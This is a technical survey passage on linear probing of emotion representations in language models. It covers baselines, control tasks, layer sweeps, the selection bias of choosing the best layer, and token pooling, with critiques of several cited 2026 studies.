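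The recipe also works on a much smaller open-weight model. In the blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong (2026) describes generating the full 205,200 stories with Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 16 hours on two graphics cards. At layer 21, the intended emotion ranked first for 9 of the 12 prompts, compared with one expected by chance. In an earlier run with only 1,500 stories, it ranked first for 6 of 12, which suggests that the number of stories matters. The evidence is informal. Hong set the pass marks, and the post's summary counts nine of eleven criteria as passed, while its table shows ten.

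Sofroniew and colleagues also tried logistic regression for a harder task: detecting a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They fitted the probe on five kinds of generated dialogue and held out 10% for testing. With 15 emotions and chance at 6.7%, it scored between 38.6% and 82.6%, depending on the kind of dialogue. They then ran it over natural documents, where the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Held-out dialogues from the same generator share those quirks, so cross-validation on them would not have exposed the problem.

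### Valence and arousal from 27 points

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, combined three of the methods above. They recorded the last token's vector for each single-label GoEmotions comment in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. For each of the 27 emotions, they subtracted the average vector for neutral comments from the average vector for that emotion. They then found the principal components of the 27 resulting vectors and used ridge regression to predict valence and arousal scores from each emotion's position on the components. The target scores were the model's own ratings of each emotion word, between −1 and +1.

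In Llama, the predicted scores correlated with the targets at r = 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These are training scores on 27 points, so they depend heavily on how many components the regression used. After centring, 27 vectors span at most 26 dimensions, and an unpenalised regression on 26 components would reproduce any 27 scores exactly. Even with 13 components, random scores would typically give an r of about 0.7. Sun and colleagues report neither the number of components nor the value of λ, and they held out no emotions, so it is hard to say how impressive 0.87 is. The first component alone reached 0.89 for valence at layer 4, which is much less likely to happen by chance. No single component did better than 0.54 for arousal.

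They also tested the two axes on material outside the fit by projecting 44,728 single words onto them and comparing the results with human ratings. The best correlation over layers was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Squaring these correlations shows that the valence axis accounts for about half of the variance in human ratings and the arousal axis for about 5%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the test, since arousal depends on a situation that an isolated word does not supply. The targets may also contribute. GoEmotions has no labels such as "calm" or "bored", so only disappointment and sadness have negative arousal scores in Llama's ratings, and an axis fitted to those ratings has little data from the low end of the scale. Steering suggests that the axis is weak but not meaningless. Adding it to the activations raised the arousal score of generated text by 0.50 on a five-point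 scale, while subtracting it lowered the score by only 0.16.

### One fit in full

Bollepally and colleagues built their ten-emotion probe from 4,000 situation descriptions in EmpatheticDialogues. For each description, they averaged the activations over tokens at each of the 29 levels of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They held out 800 descriptions for testing, using one random split balanced by emotion.

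On the other 3,200 texts, they fitted a separate probe at each level, once with an L2 penalty and once with an L1 penalty. They tried nine values of λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ for L2, and eleven from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² for L1. Choosing among them by five-fold cross-validation takes 2,900 fits over the 29 levels. Each fold trains on 2,560 texts in 3,072 dimensions, so a probe without a penalty could have fitted any labels perfectly.

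Cross-validation also picked the level, layer 11 for L2. Only then did Bollepally and colleagues use the 800 test texts, once for each penalty:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| L2 probe, shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average, layer 11 | 52.1% |
| L2 probe on the initial token vectors | 54.5% |
| Word-count baseline (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| L1 probe | 60.9% |
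| L2 probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. The nearest-class-average method scales each dimension, then assigns a text to the emotion whose average vector is closest. It uses the same class averages as a difference-of-means direction and ignores correlations between dimensions. The L2 probe scores 11.5 points higher on the same vectors, so those correlations probably matter a good deal here.

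Emotion accounts for only a small part of these vectors. The average vectors of any two emotions have a cosine similarity above 0.99 before the common mean is subtracted. The ratio of scatter between emotions to scatter within them is highest at layer 13, where it is still less than a tenth.

The L1 probe set 63.4% of its weights to zero and lost only 2.7 points of accuracy, or about 22 of the 800 texts. It still used from 858 dimensions for "lonely" to 1,318 for "afraid". These numbers fit Bollepally and colleagues' conclusion that the information is spread over many partly redundant dimensions. Which dimensions the probe kept is less meaningful, because an L1 penalty may keep either of two dimensions that carry nearly the same information.

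More data would have helped only a little. The L2 probe scored 58.7% on the test set with 80 training texts per emotion, 63.2% with 240, and 63.6% with the full 320. The smallest training set had only 800 texts in 3,072 dimensions, so a well-chosen penalty can produce a useful probe even far below the separability limit.

The word-count baseline is 44.6 points above chance and the L2 probe 53.6, so the baseline reaches 83% of the probe's above-chance accuracy. That ratio doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from words, because the two may be right on different texts. The probe was right on about 509 test texts and the baseline on about 437, and the overlap could be anywhere from 146 to 437 texts. Comparing the predictions text by text would show the overlap, but the probe may not have relied on words even where both were right. For example, a text that ends "I'm so thankful"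 after describing a mother's help conveys gratitude through both the word and the situation, and a probe could get it right from either.

The remaining nine points are more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be luck. Layer 11 therefore makes information available that word counts miss. The probe on the initial token vectors supports this conclusion. Those vectors carry word identity before any layer has processed the context, and the probe on them does no better than the word counts. These results do not establish whether the extra information concerns emotion.

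Bollepally and colleagues also report gains for selected pairs of emotions:

| Pair | Word counts | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious–grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% | +10.5 |
| Sad–hopeful | 88.1% | 97.5% | +9.4 |
| Devastated–sad | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.7 |
| Angry–furious | 57.2% | 60.9% | +3.7 |
| Afraid–terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% | −1.1 |

The largest gains are for pairs with opposite valence. The activations add nothing to the word counts for "afraid" against "terrified", which differ mostly in intensity. For anyone who wants to probe degrees of fear, that last row is more useful than the overall 63.6%.

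The paper is a preprint with an unfinished appendix. One sentence about how emotion changes over the course of the model's replies still contains a bracketed instruction to insert the observed pattern and values. This placeholder does not affect the probe results, but it shows that nobody checked the whole text carefully before it appeared.

### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to repeat the entire procedure with the training labels shuffled. Bollepally and colleagues got 10.6% this way, well within sampling error of the 10% expected by chance. A score clearly above chance would have suggested a fault, such as the input containing the label.

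Passing the shuffled-label control shows little about what the probe has learned. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to words as well as to emotions, so a probe that only detects the word "furious" also drops to chance. The control also fails to detect near-copies of training texts in the test set, because after shuffling, a training text's label no longer helps predict the label of its copy.

For valence and arousal, the same idea needs a different formula. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffles the target values ten times, averages the resulting errors, and reports

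error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

A valence probe with an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 when the scores are shuffled, would have an error reduction of 0.4. An error reduction of zero means the probe does no better than it does with shuffled scores.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

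They tested this on part-of-speech labels, using ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have memorised nearly everything. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

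Later descriptions of control tasks sometimes omit that each word has a fixed label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This omission matters for emotion probes because each text has one label and usually occurs once. If every text gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything that carries over to new texts, and the control task is the same as the shuffled-label control.

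A useful control task for emotion has to attach the random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that would transfer well. Its probes predict whether the activations from a reasoning step will help the model reach the answer, and the obvious shortcut is the step's position. One control gives every position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position. Both use the real probe's folds and penalty. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they relied on more than position.

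For emotion texts, the controls could use topic instead of position. Giving each topic a random label would measure how easily the probe can recognise topics. Shuffling the real labels among texts on the same topic would show how much accuracy the probe can get from topic alone, for instance because most texts about births are labelled joy. The shuffle requires several texts per topic, with more than one emotion among them.

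*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity because random labels do not guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, since the representation may help with the control task too. The paper's probe learns a prompt for the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. It therefore ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

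### An untrained network

Another control keeps the same texts, labels and probe but replaces the model with one that has the same architecture and random weights. Any performance the probe still achieves cannot come from what the original model learned.

Wilam ran this control on OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model. The probe had to tell whether a token in a Python program was playing its normal role, such as "for" starting a loop, or another role, such as appearing in a comment. The token is the same in both cases, so the probe could not use its identity to tell them apart. Over 164 such constructs, the median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained network and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens of training. Shuffled labels gave 0.50.

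An untrained network is a stricter comparison than chance because its random attention weights still bring in some information from the surrounding tokens, which a probe can use. For emotion texts the untrained score could be much higher, since the words differ between classes and random layers do not erase word identity. It would then serve as another lexical baseline, with the advantage of giving the probe the same number of inputs as the trained model does.

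Wilam's tasks were too easy for accuracy to rank layers or checkpoints, because nearly nine in ten constructs scored 0.99 or higher from the first checkpoint on. The median distance of held-out examples from the probe's decision boundary still changed, from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5 and later 14.8. An emotion probe with an AUROC of 1.000, like those on the early AIPsy-Affect vignettes, has the same limitation, so comparing layers requires either harder texts or a measure that has not reached its maximum.

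## Choosing the layer

To choose a layer, researchers usually run a layer sweep: they fit the same probe separately at every layer and compare the scores. One run of the model per text supplies the vectors for all the layers, so the extra cost is small. For the 4,000 texts of Bollepally and colleagues, 29 levels of 3,072 numbers come to about 356 million numbers, or 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. A sweep has four steps:

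1. Fix the texts, labels, token position and kind of probe, and use the same training and validation texts at every layer.
2. Run each text through the model once and save its vector at every layer.
3. At each layer, compute the scaling and choose λ afresh from the training texts, because vectors usually get longer with depth.
4. Score every probe on the same validation texts and plot the scores against the layer, with chance and the lexical baseline on the same plot.

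Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 10 of 16 and layer 20 of 32 both have a relative depth of 62.5%. Some researchers assign 0 to the initial token vectors, while others assign it to the output of the first layer, so published numbers for the same layer can differ by one.

### The usual curve, and how the prompt changes it

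In most sweeps, the score rises steeply through the early layers and then stays roughly level for many layers. In some, it declines towards the end. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, got several of these curve shapes from one model. They probed the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six emotions, using event descriptions from crowd-enVENT and a set of tweets. The model received the text alone in one condition, and in another it first received a short question asking which emotion the text expressed.

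| Layer | Events, text only | Events, with question | Tweets, text only | Tweets, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 23 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

Always giving the most common answer would be right 17% of the time on the events and 35% on the tweets. For the tweets, the best layers without a question are in the first quarter of the network, scoring 0.57, while the best with the question are layers 25 to 27, scoring 0.81.

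Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the difference to what the model has to predict next. After the question, the next word is likely to name an emotion, so the later layers keep information about emotion. Without the question, they may replace it with information more useful for continuing the tweet. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* similarly explains a slight drop in accuracy at the final layer. In that study, accuracy was highest at layer 14 of 28 in Llama 3.2-3B and layer 27 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The study tested only five depths per model, so the true peaks could be several layers away.

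This could explain why two papers from 2025 disagreed. Di Palma and colleagues gave the model no instruction and found emotion in the early layers, while Tak and colleagues asked for the emotion and found it in the middle layers. But asking for the emotion is not enough to produce the late rise. When Maheswaran and Desarkar tried a longer instruction with the same purpose, accuracy on the tweets was only 0.56 at the last layer, about the same as with no instruction. Their data do not show which feature of the wording matters. A layer chosen with one prompt may therefore be a poor choice with another, even if both ask for the same thing.

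### Tak and colleagues: ten models and three places to probe

Tak and colleagues compared layers in ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. Their main prompt gave two worked examples (a birth labelled "joy" and a dog's death labelled "sadness"), then a crowd-enVENT text and the word "Answer:". They took the highest-scoring of 13 emotion names as the model's answer. The models matched the writer's label about 40% of the time or more. The researchers kept only the texts that each model labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700 per model.

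They fitted separate linear probes to the attention output aₗ, the feed-forward output mₗ and the residual stream hₗ at the last token of each layer. In all ten models, accuracy on held-out texts rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy from the residual stream did not increase significantly after layer 10 of 16. Results for the feed-forward outputs closely followed those for the residual stream, while results for the attention outputs were more scattered but also trended upward.

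A probe with one hidden layer, which can use more than a weighted sum, did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B. It also peaked around layer 10. So part of the rise in a linear sweep comes from existing information becoming easier for a linear probe to read.

Tak and colleagues kept only the texts that each model labelled correctly, so each model had its own set, and some differences between models may come from differences in the texts.

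Tak and colleagues then tested which layers the model's answer depends on. In activation patching, they copied an activation from the run on one text into the run on another and checked whether the second answer changed to match the first. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the last token's residual stream had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 on it usually transferred the emotion. This is expected in the last layers, where the last token's vector holds nearly everything that determines the answer. The result for attention outputs is more informative because copying them worked only around layers 9 to 11. Setting them to zero in later layers hardly affected the answer.

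The middle layers mattered for emotion with all four prompt templates and with different numbers of examples. As a control, Tak and colleagues kept the format but asked for the first word of each text. The final layers mattered most for that task, so the format alone does not explain why the middle layers matter for emotion.

### Why a plateau may contain no new work

Patching produced a narrow peak, but probing the attention outputs did not. Probes could decode emotion even from outputs that barely affected the answer, so a high probe score at a layer is weak evidence that the model computes or uses the emotion there.

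The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever layer 9 adds is still there at layer 12 unless something in between cancels it. A probe at layer 12 can therefore be accurate even if layers 10 to 12 did nothing with the emotion. For this reason, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) selects the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most steeply, as long as accuracy there is close to the maximum.

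*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a study of six levels of cognitive difficulty, likewise attributes its plateau in probe accuracy to information that the residual stream preserves. Steady accuracy across layers is not enough to establish that, because probes fitted separately at each layer could score the same even if every layer rewrote the information in a new direction. The layers where steering changes the output can also differ from those where probes are accurate.

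### Matching the emotions to human ratings

Layers can also be compared by how the emotions are arranged relative to one another. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, did this for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32. They asked each model to classify GoEmotions comments, kept the ones it labelled correctly, and averaged the activations over all tokens. At each layer, they then did the following:

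1. They fitted a linear probe for every pair of emotions and used its test accuracy as the distance between the two. Emotions that are hard to tell apart count as close.
2. They used multidimensional scaling to place the emotions on a flat map that reproduces these distances as well as possible.
3. They rotated and resized the map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal for up to 17 of the emotion words.
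4. They shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times to see how good a fit chance would produce.

The fit was significant at the 5% level in 36 of the 42 Gemma layers and 17 of the 32 Mistral layers, including Mistral's last 14. In the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, it was significant in 34 of 80 layers, mostly late ones. About two of Gemma's 42 layers would be significant by chance. But neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the 36 significant layers amount to far fewer than 36 independent confirmations.

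The count also depends on the method. With UMAP, which mainly preserves close neighbours, it was 41 layers in Gemma but only 10 in Mistral. When Choi and Weber measured distance by the angle between average vectors, without probes, they found broad agreement across all layers. Their result is good evidence that valence and arousal shape these representations in many layers, but much weaker evidence about exactly where this begins.

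### When valence disappears from the first component

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared emotion layouts with human ratings, but they used only the first principal component for valence. They had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then ran both sets of stories through both models. At each layer, they computed emotion directions much as Sofroniew and colleagues had and correlated the first component with the ratings.

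| Model | Layer | r, Apertus stories | r, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| | 13 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| | 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| | 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | 18 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Apertus-8B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| | 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| | 22 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| | 26 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation collapses between layers 16 and 17 and never gets above 0.21 again. In Apertus-8B, it rises around layers 19 to 22. (The paper's text says that it exceeds 0.60 at layer 21 with both sets of stories, but the per-layer values put this at layer 20 for one and layer 22 for the other.)

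It would be easy to conclude that Gemma-4-E4B forgets valence after layer 16. Van der Ben and colleagues have evidence against this from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the emotions' arrangement is at two layers, ignoring rotation. If X and Y hold the centred emotion vectors at the two layers, with one emotion per row, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For Gemma-4-E4B, the CKA between any two layers was at least 0.73, so the arrangement changed only gradually while the correlation collapsed.

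A simplified case with two directions shows how both can be true. Suppose the emotions vary along a valence direction with variance 4 and along an unrelated direction, perhaps how formal the stories are, with variance 3. Valence has the larger variance, so it is the first principal component. At the next layer, valence still has variance 4, but the unrelated direction now has variance 5. The first component switches to that direction, and its correlation with valence falls from 1 to 0. The CKA between the two layers is 31 / (5 × 6.40), or 0.97. The second component now holds all the valence information. A probe trained on valence labels would still find it, because training fits the probe to the direction that predicts the labels, however small its variance.

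Some of the values for Gemma-4-E4B seem to reflect a change in the order of the components. With the Apertus stories, the correlation jumps from 0.06 to 0.79 between layers 12 and 13, which such a change explains more easily than one layer creating valence. In Apertus-8B, the correlation stays between 0.015 and 0.016 from layer 2 to layer 9, and the CKA between these layers is close to 1. One dominant direction unrelated to valence would produce this pattern, so a trained probe might succeed in those layers too.

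However, a high CKA does not prove that valence survives. If valence had variance 1 and the other direction variance 4, a layer could erase valence completely and the CKA would still be 0.97. To find out whether valence survives in Gemma-4-E4B, someone would have to fit a valence probe at layer 17 or later and test it on held-out emotions, which van der Ben and colleagues did not do.

### How much the best layer flatters a probe

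A sweep produces many scores, and the highest one is usually too high. Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is 64% at each of 32 layers and the test set has 800 texts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 800) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. If the errors at the 32 layers were independent, the highest score would on average be 2.07 standard errors above the truth. A researcher who reported the best layer would report about 67.5% instead of 64%. With 100 test texts, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the reported accuracy would be about 74%.

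Real layers are not independent. They share the test texts, and neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their probes make many of the same mistakes. If two probes gave identical answers, picking the better one would gain nothing. Suppose that the errors at any two layers have a correlation of ρ. Part of each error is then common to all the layers and cannot favour one over another. Only the rest affects the choice, and the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

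| | Excess with 800 texts | Excess with 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 independent layers | 3.5 points | 9.9 points |
| 32 layers, ρ = 0.8 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| One layer fixed in advance | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that all layers are equally good. If one layer is clearly better than the rest, luck has less influence on the choice and the excess is smaller.

Picking the layer with the highest correlation can produce most of an apparent effect in a small study. With the Apertus stories, van der Ben and colleagues report absolute correlations between the second component and arousal, and the highest was 0.21 in each model. For 171 emotions, chance correlations have a standard error of about 0.08, and the largest of 40 independent chance values would be about 0.19 in absolute size. So 0.21 is hardly evidence that the component tracks arousal. Their highest correlations for valence,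 between 0.72 and 0.83, are much too high to explain this way.

Choi and Weber used three layers instead of one for a steering experiment because a single lucky score could decide which layer came first. But they picked the three with the largest increase in accuracy over the layer before, and a difference between two noisy scores can be noisier than either score. Any rule based on the steepest rise has the same problem.

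### Why the best layer changes

The best layer can differ between affect labels in the same model. In Gemma-4-E4B with the Gemma stories, the first component's correlation with valence peaks at layer 16, where the second component's correlation with arousal is only 0.17. The arousal correlation peaks at 0.43 in layer 36, where the valence correlation is 0.12. A probe that only separates emotional from neutral text may reach its peak performance at a much earlier layer than one that identifies the emotion.

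The best layer can also depend on which emotions the probe has to separate. For the speech model in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the best of 32 layers was 27 for angry against happy and 17 for happy against surprise. These differences may not mean much, though. All the two-way accuracies in the paper's table are multiples of 1/120, which suggests about 120 recordings per comparison and a standard error near four points. Layer 24, already chosen for steering, scored only 1.7 points below the best layer for angry against happy, and layer 8 scored 3.4 points below the best for happy against surprise.

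Accuracy doesn't help in choosing a layer when many layers score at or near the maximum. In Gemma-2-9B, the average accuracy of Choi and Weber's pairwise probes was above 0.9 at every layer. Maheswaran and Desarkar tested 463 dialogue items in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy rounded to 1.00 at all 16 layers from 16 to 31. The same probe reached only 0.75 in the 3B model. They attribute such differences to model size, but a perfect score on human-assigned emotion labels is also a reason to check for near-duplicates across the training and test sets.

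The best layer also depends on the texts, partly because some state their emotion more clearly than others. Maheswaran and Desarkar also computed a direction for each emotion from the differences between pairs of texts. For anger in Llama-3.1-8B, this direction worked best at layer 21 with model-written texts and at layer 30 with crowd-enVENT. The exact layers are uncertain, because each was the best of 32 and the test reused the training texts in new pairs.

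Copying a layer number from another paper is therefore risky. Even for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, Bollepally and colleagues found the highest accuracy at layer 11, on a plateau from layer 8 to layer 17, while *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* found it at layer 14. The results are compatible, since both layers lie on the plateau, but a reader who compared only the best layers could think they conflict.

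### A rule for selecting the layer

The layer, like λ, should be chosen on validation data, not on the final test texts. Either selection or ordinary sampling error alone could explain why Bollepally and colleagues' probe scored two points lower on the test set than in cross-validation.

A paper should plot the probe's performance at every layer, alongside chance, the lexical baseline and some measure of uncertainty. It should also give the prompt and the number of layers tried, since picking the best of 32 layers inflates the score more than picking the best of three.

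A layer in the middle of a plateau, where accuracy stays level across many layers, is a safer choice than a single peak. Comparing the probes' predictions text by text helps show which layers belong to the plateau. For example, the layer 11 probe might be right on 30 validation texts that the layer 15 probe gets wrong, and wrong on 22 that the layer 15 probe gets right. With 800 texts, the difference is one point and its standard error is √52 / 800, or 0.9 points, so there is no good reason to prefer layer 11. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.4 points and could hide real differences elsewhere on the curve.

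To see how much the exact layer matters, one can apply the layer-11 probe's weights to the vectors at layers 10 and 12, scaling each layer's vectors with that layer's own training mean and standard deviations. If accuracy hardly changes, the same direction works across these layers and the exact choice matters little. If accuracy drops sharply but a new probe fitted at layer 12 does as well as the original did at layer 11, the information is still available at layer 12 in a different form, and the layer-11 probe is usable only at layer 11. Accuracy is a better guide here than the angle between the two probes' directions, because even probes fitted at the same layer on different halves of the training data can point in noticeably different directions.

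## Choosing the token position and pooling

A layer sweep keeps the token position fixed, and a different position can change the whole curve. At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, the ten-emotion probe of Bollepally and colleagues was 54.5% accurate. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong got 14.3% at layer 0 with seven emotions, which is exactly chance. Bollepally and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, so their probe received information about every word, while Zhang and Zhong used only the last token. In a chat prompt, that token is normally the same marker after every text, so its vector can't differ between emotions until attention has brought in information from earlier tokens.

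### What one token's vector can contain

Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "Great" is the same at every layer in "Great, another parking ticket." and "Great, we won!" An average over the first sentence therefore includes a vector that contains no information about the ticket.

The extreme case is the first token, a marker that opens every text and has nothing before it. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of choosing or combining tokens, and the probe that used the first token had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, found that linear probes for task labels were right 47–57% of the time at the first token and 82–90% near the end.

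A late token is not necessarily a good summary, though. Language models learn to predict the next token, so the vector at a full stop mainly has to help predict how the next sentence begins, which may or may not depend on the emotion.

The information in a late token also depends on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two messages about a marriage, one saying things had been "really hard" lately and the other "really good". Both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. On the words about the party, the "happy" direction's activation differed substantially between the messages in late layers but hardly at all in early ones, so an early-layer probe on those words would miss the contrast.

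The token position can also determine which person's emotion a probe detects. In 16 other texts, Sofroniew and colleagues described two people with different emotions and then mentioned both again. At a word such as "her" that referred back to one of them, activation along the direction for that person's emotion rose in later layers, while activation along the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low.

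### The options

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of a text's n tokens at the chosen layer:

| Option | What the probe receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Last content token | hₙ, from the last word or punctuation mark | The result depends on how the text ends |
| Average | (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ | An emotion present in few tokens gets diluted |
| Average after an initial stretch | The same, from a fixed token onwards | Short texts have no tokens left |
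| Maximum | The largest value in each dimension, or the highest token score | One unusual token can decide the result |
| Learned weighting | Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, with weights αᵢ fitted in training | More parameters can overfit |
| End-of-turn token | The marker that closes the user's message | It exists only in chat format |
| Colon before the reply | The last token before the assistant's reply | It may reflect the reply more than the message |

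For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and then scoring gives the same result as scoring every token and then averaging:

w·((1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ) + b = (1/n) Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe in the second form, without the constant. This form is useful for checking a probe because the token scores show which words produced the result.

"Maximum" can mean two things. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) defines it as the largest value in each dimension, which can combine values from many tokens into a vector that no single token had. Other researchers score each token with the probe and keep the highest score. A paper needs to specify which definition it used.

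Learned weighting adds a second trained vector q. In the version that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the weights are

αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

and training fits q together with the classifier. Because the weights depend on the activations, the result is no longer a linear probe in the strict sense. Its score can't be compared directly with that of a plain weighted sum.

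### The dilution calculation

Suppose a text has 80 tokens and only 8 of them carry a signal. The projections of those 8 onto the probe's direction are higher by s in angry texts than in calm ones, while the other 72 show no difference. Every token's projection also has random noise with a standard deviation of σ.

Averaging over all 80 tokens reduces the signal from s to 0.1s. If the noise is independent from token to token, it falls by a factor of √80, to 0.112σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.89 s/σ, compared with s/σ for one of the 8 signal tokens. So averaging is slightly worse than using a token known to carry the signal, but far better than using one of the other 72. In general, if k of n tokens carry the signal, averaging beats a single signal token when k is greater than √n.

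Noise is rarely independent, because all the tokens in a text share its topic and style. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.2 and 80 tokens, this is 0.21σ², so the average is only as precise as one over about five independent tokens. However long the text, the standard deviation never falls below √ρ σ, or 0.45σ. The signal, however, still falls to a tenth. With s = 2σ, normally distributed noise and equally common classes, the accuracies are:

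| What the probe uses | Independent noise | Noise correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One signal token | 84% | 84% |
| Average over the 8 signal tokens | 99.8% | 97% |
| Average over all 80 tokens | 81% | 59% |
| One of the other 72 tokens | 50% | 50% |

The second row shows what learned weighting could gain if it found the right tokens. A fitted probe may do better than the third row suggests by using other dimensions to cancel some of the shared noise.

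The calculation leaves out the effect of attention, which can copy emotional information forward to later tokens. The last token may therefore carry a stronger signal than any of the words that expressed the emotion, but this has to be measured.

### Measured differences between pooling methods

For sentiment in reviews, probes on the last token and on the average over tokens work about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both on Yelp reviews in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The last token gave AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.983. Averaging raised these by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the gains was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Averaging was slightly worse for predicting whether an answer is true. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review, which would explain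 why averaging does not hurt sentiment probes.

Keeping only the highest token score lowered the AUROC for sentiment by between 0.043 and 0.078. This is weak evidence against max pooling itself, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction on last tokens and then applied it to all the other tokens, whereas they fitted a new direction for averaging.

Agarwal's comparison covers 17 concepts in three models, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Few of the concepts are emotional, but they include frustration and the sentiment of film reviews. Averaged over concepts and models, the AUROCs were:

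| Pooling | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average within segments, then combine | 0.780 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.770 |
| Average over the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |

The differences look small partly because every reasonable method did well on the easy concepts and badly on the hard ones. On medium-difficulty concepts, such as frustration and film-review sentiment, the segment method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal chose each model's layer by the AUROC of plain averaging, which could favour averaging a little, but the methods ranked nearly the same at other layers.

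The AUROC for texts expressing causation was 0.39, well below chance, which suggests a problem with the data split. For causation and frustration, the negative examples are rewritten copies of the positive ones. If a text is in the test set and its near-copy with the opposite label is in the training set, a probe will tend to misclassify the text. The figures for frustration could be too low for the same reason.

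No method is best for every label. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. The paper attributes the second result to the signal being in few tokens, as in the dilution example.

### Reading the text or reading the answer

A classification prompt usually presents the text, asks which emotion it expresses, and ends just before the model's answer. A probe on the last token then receives the vector from which the model is about to produce an emotion word.

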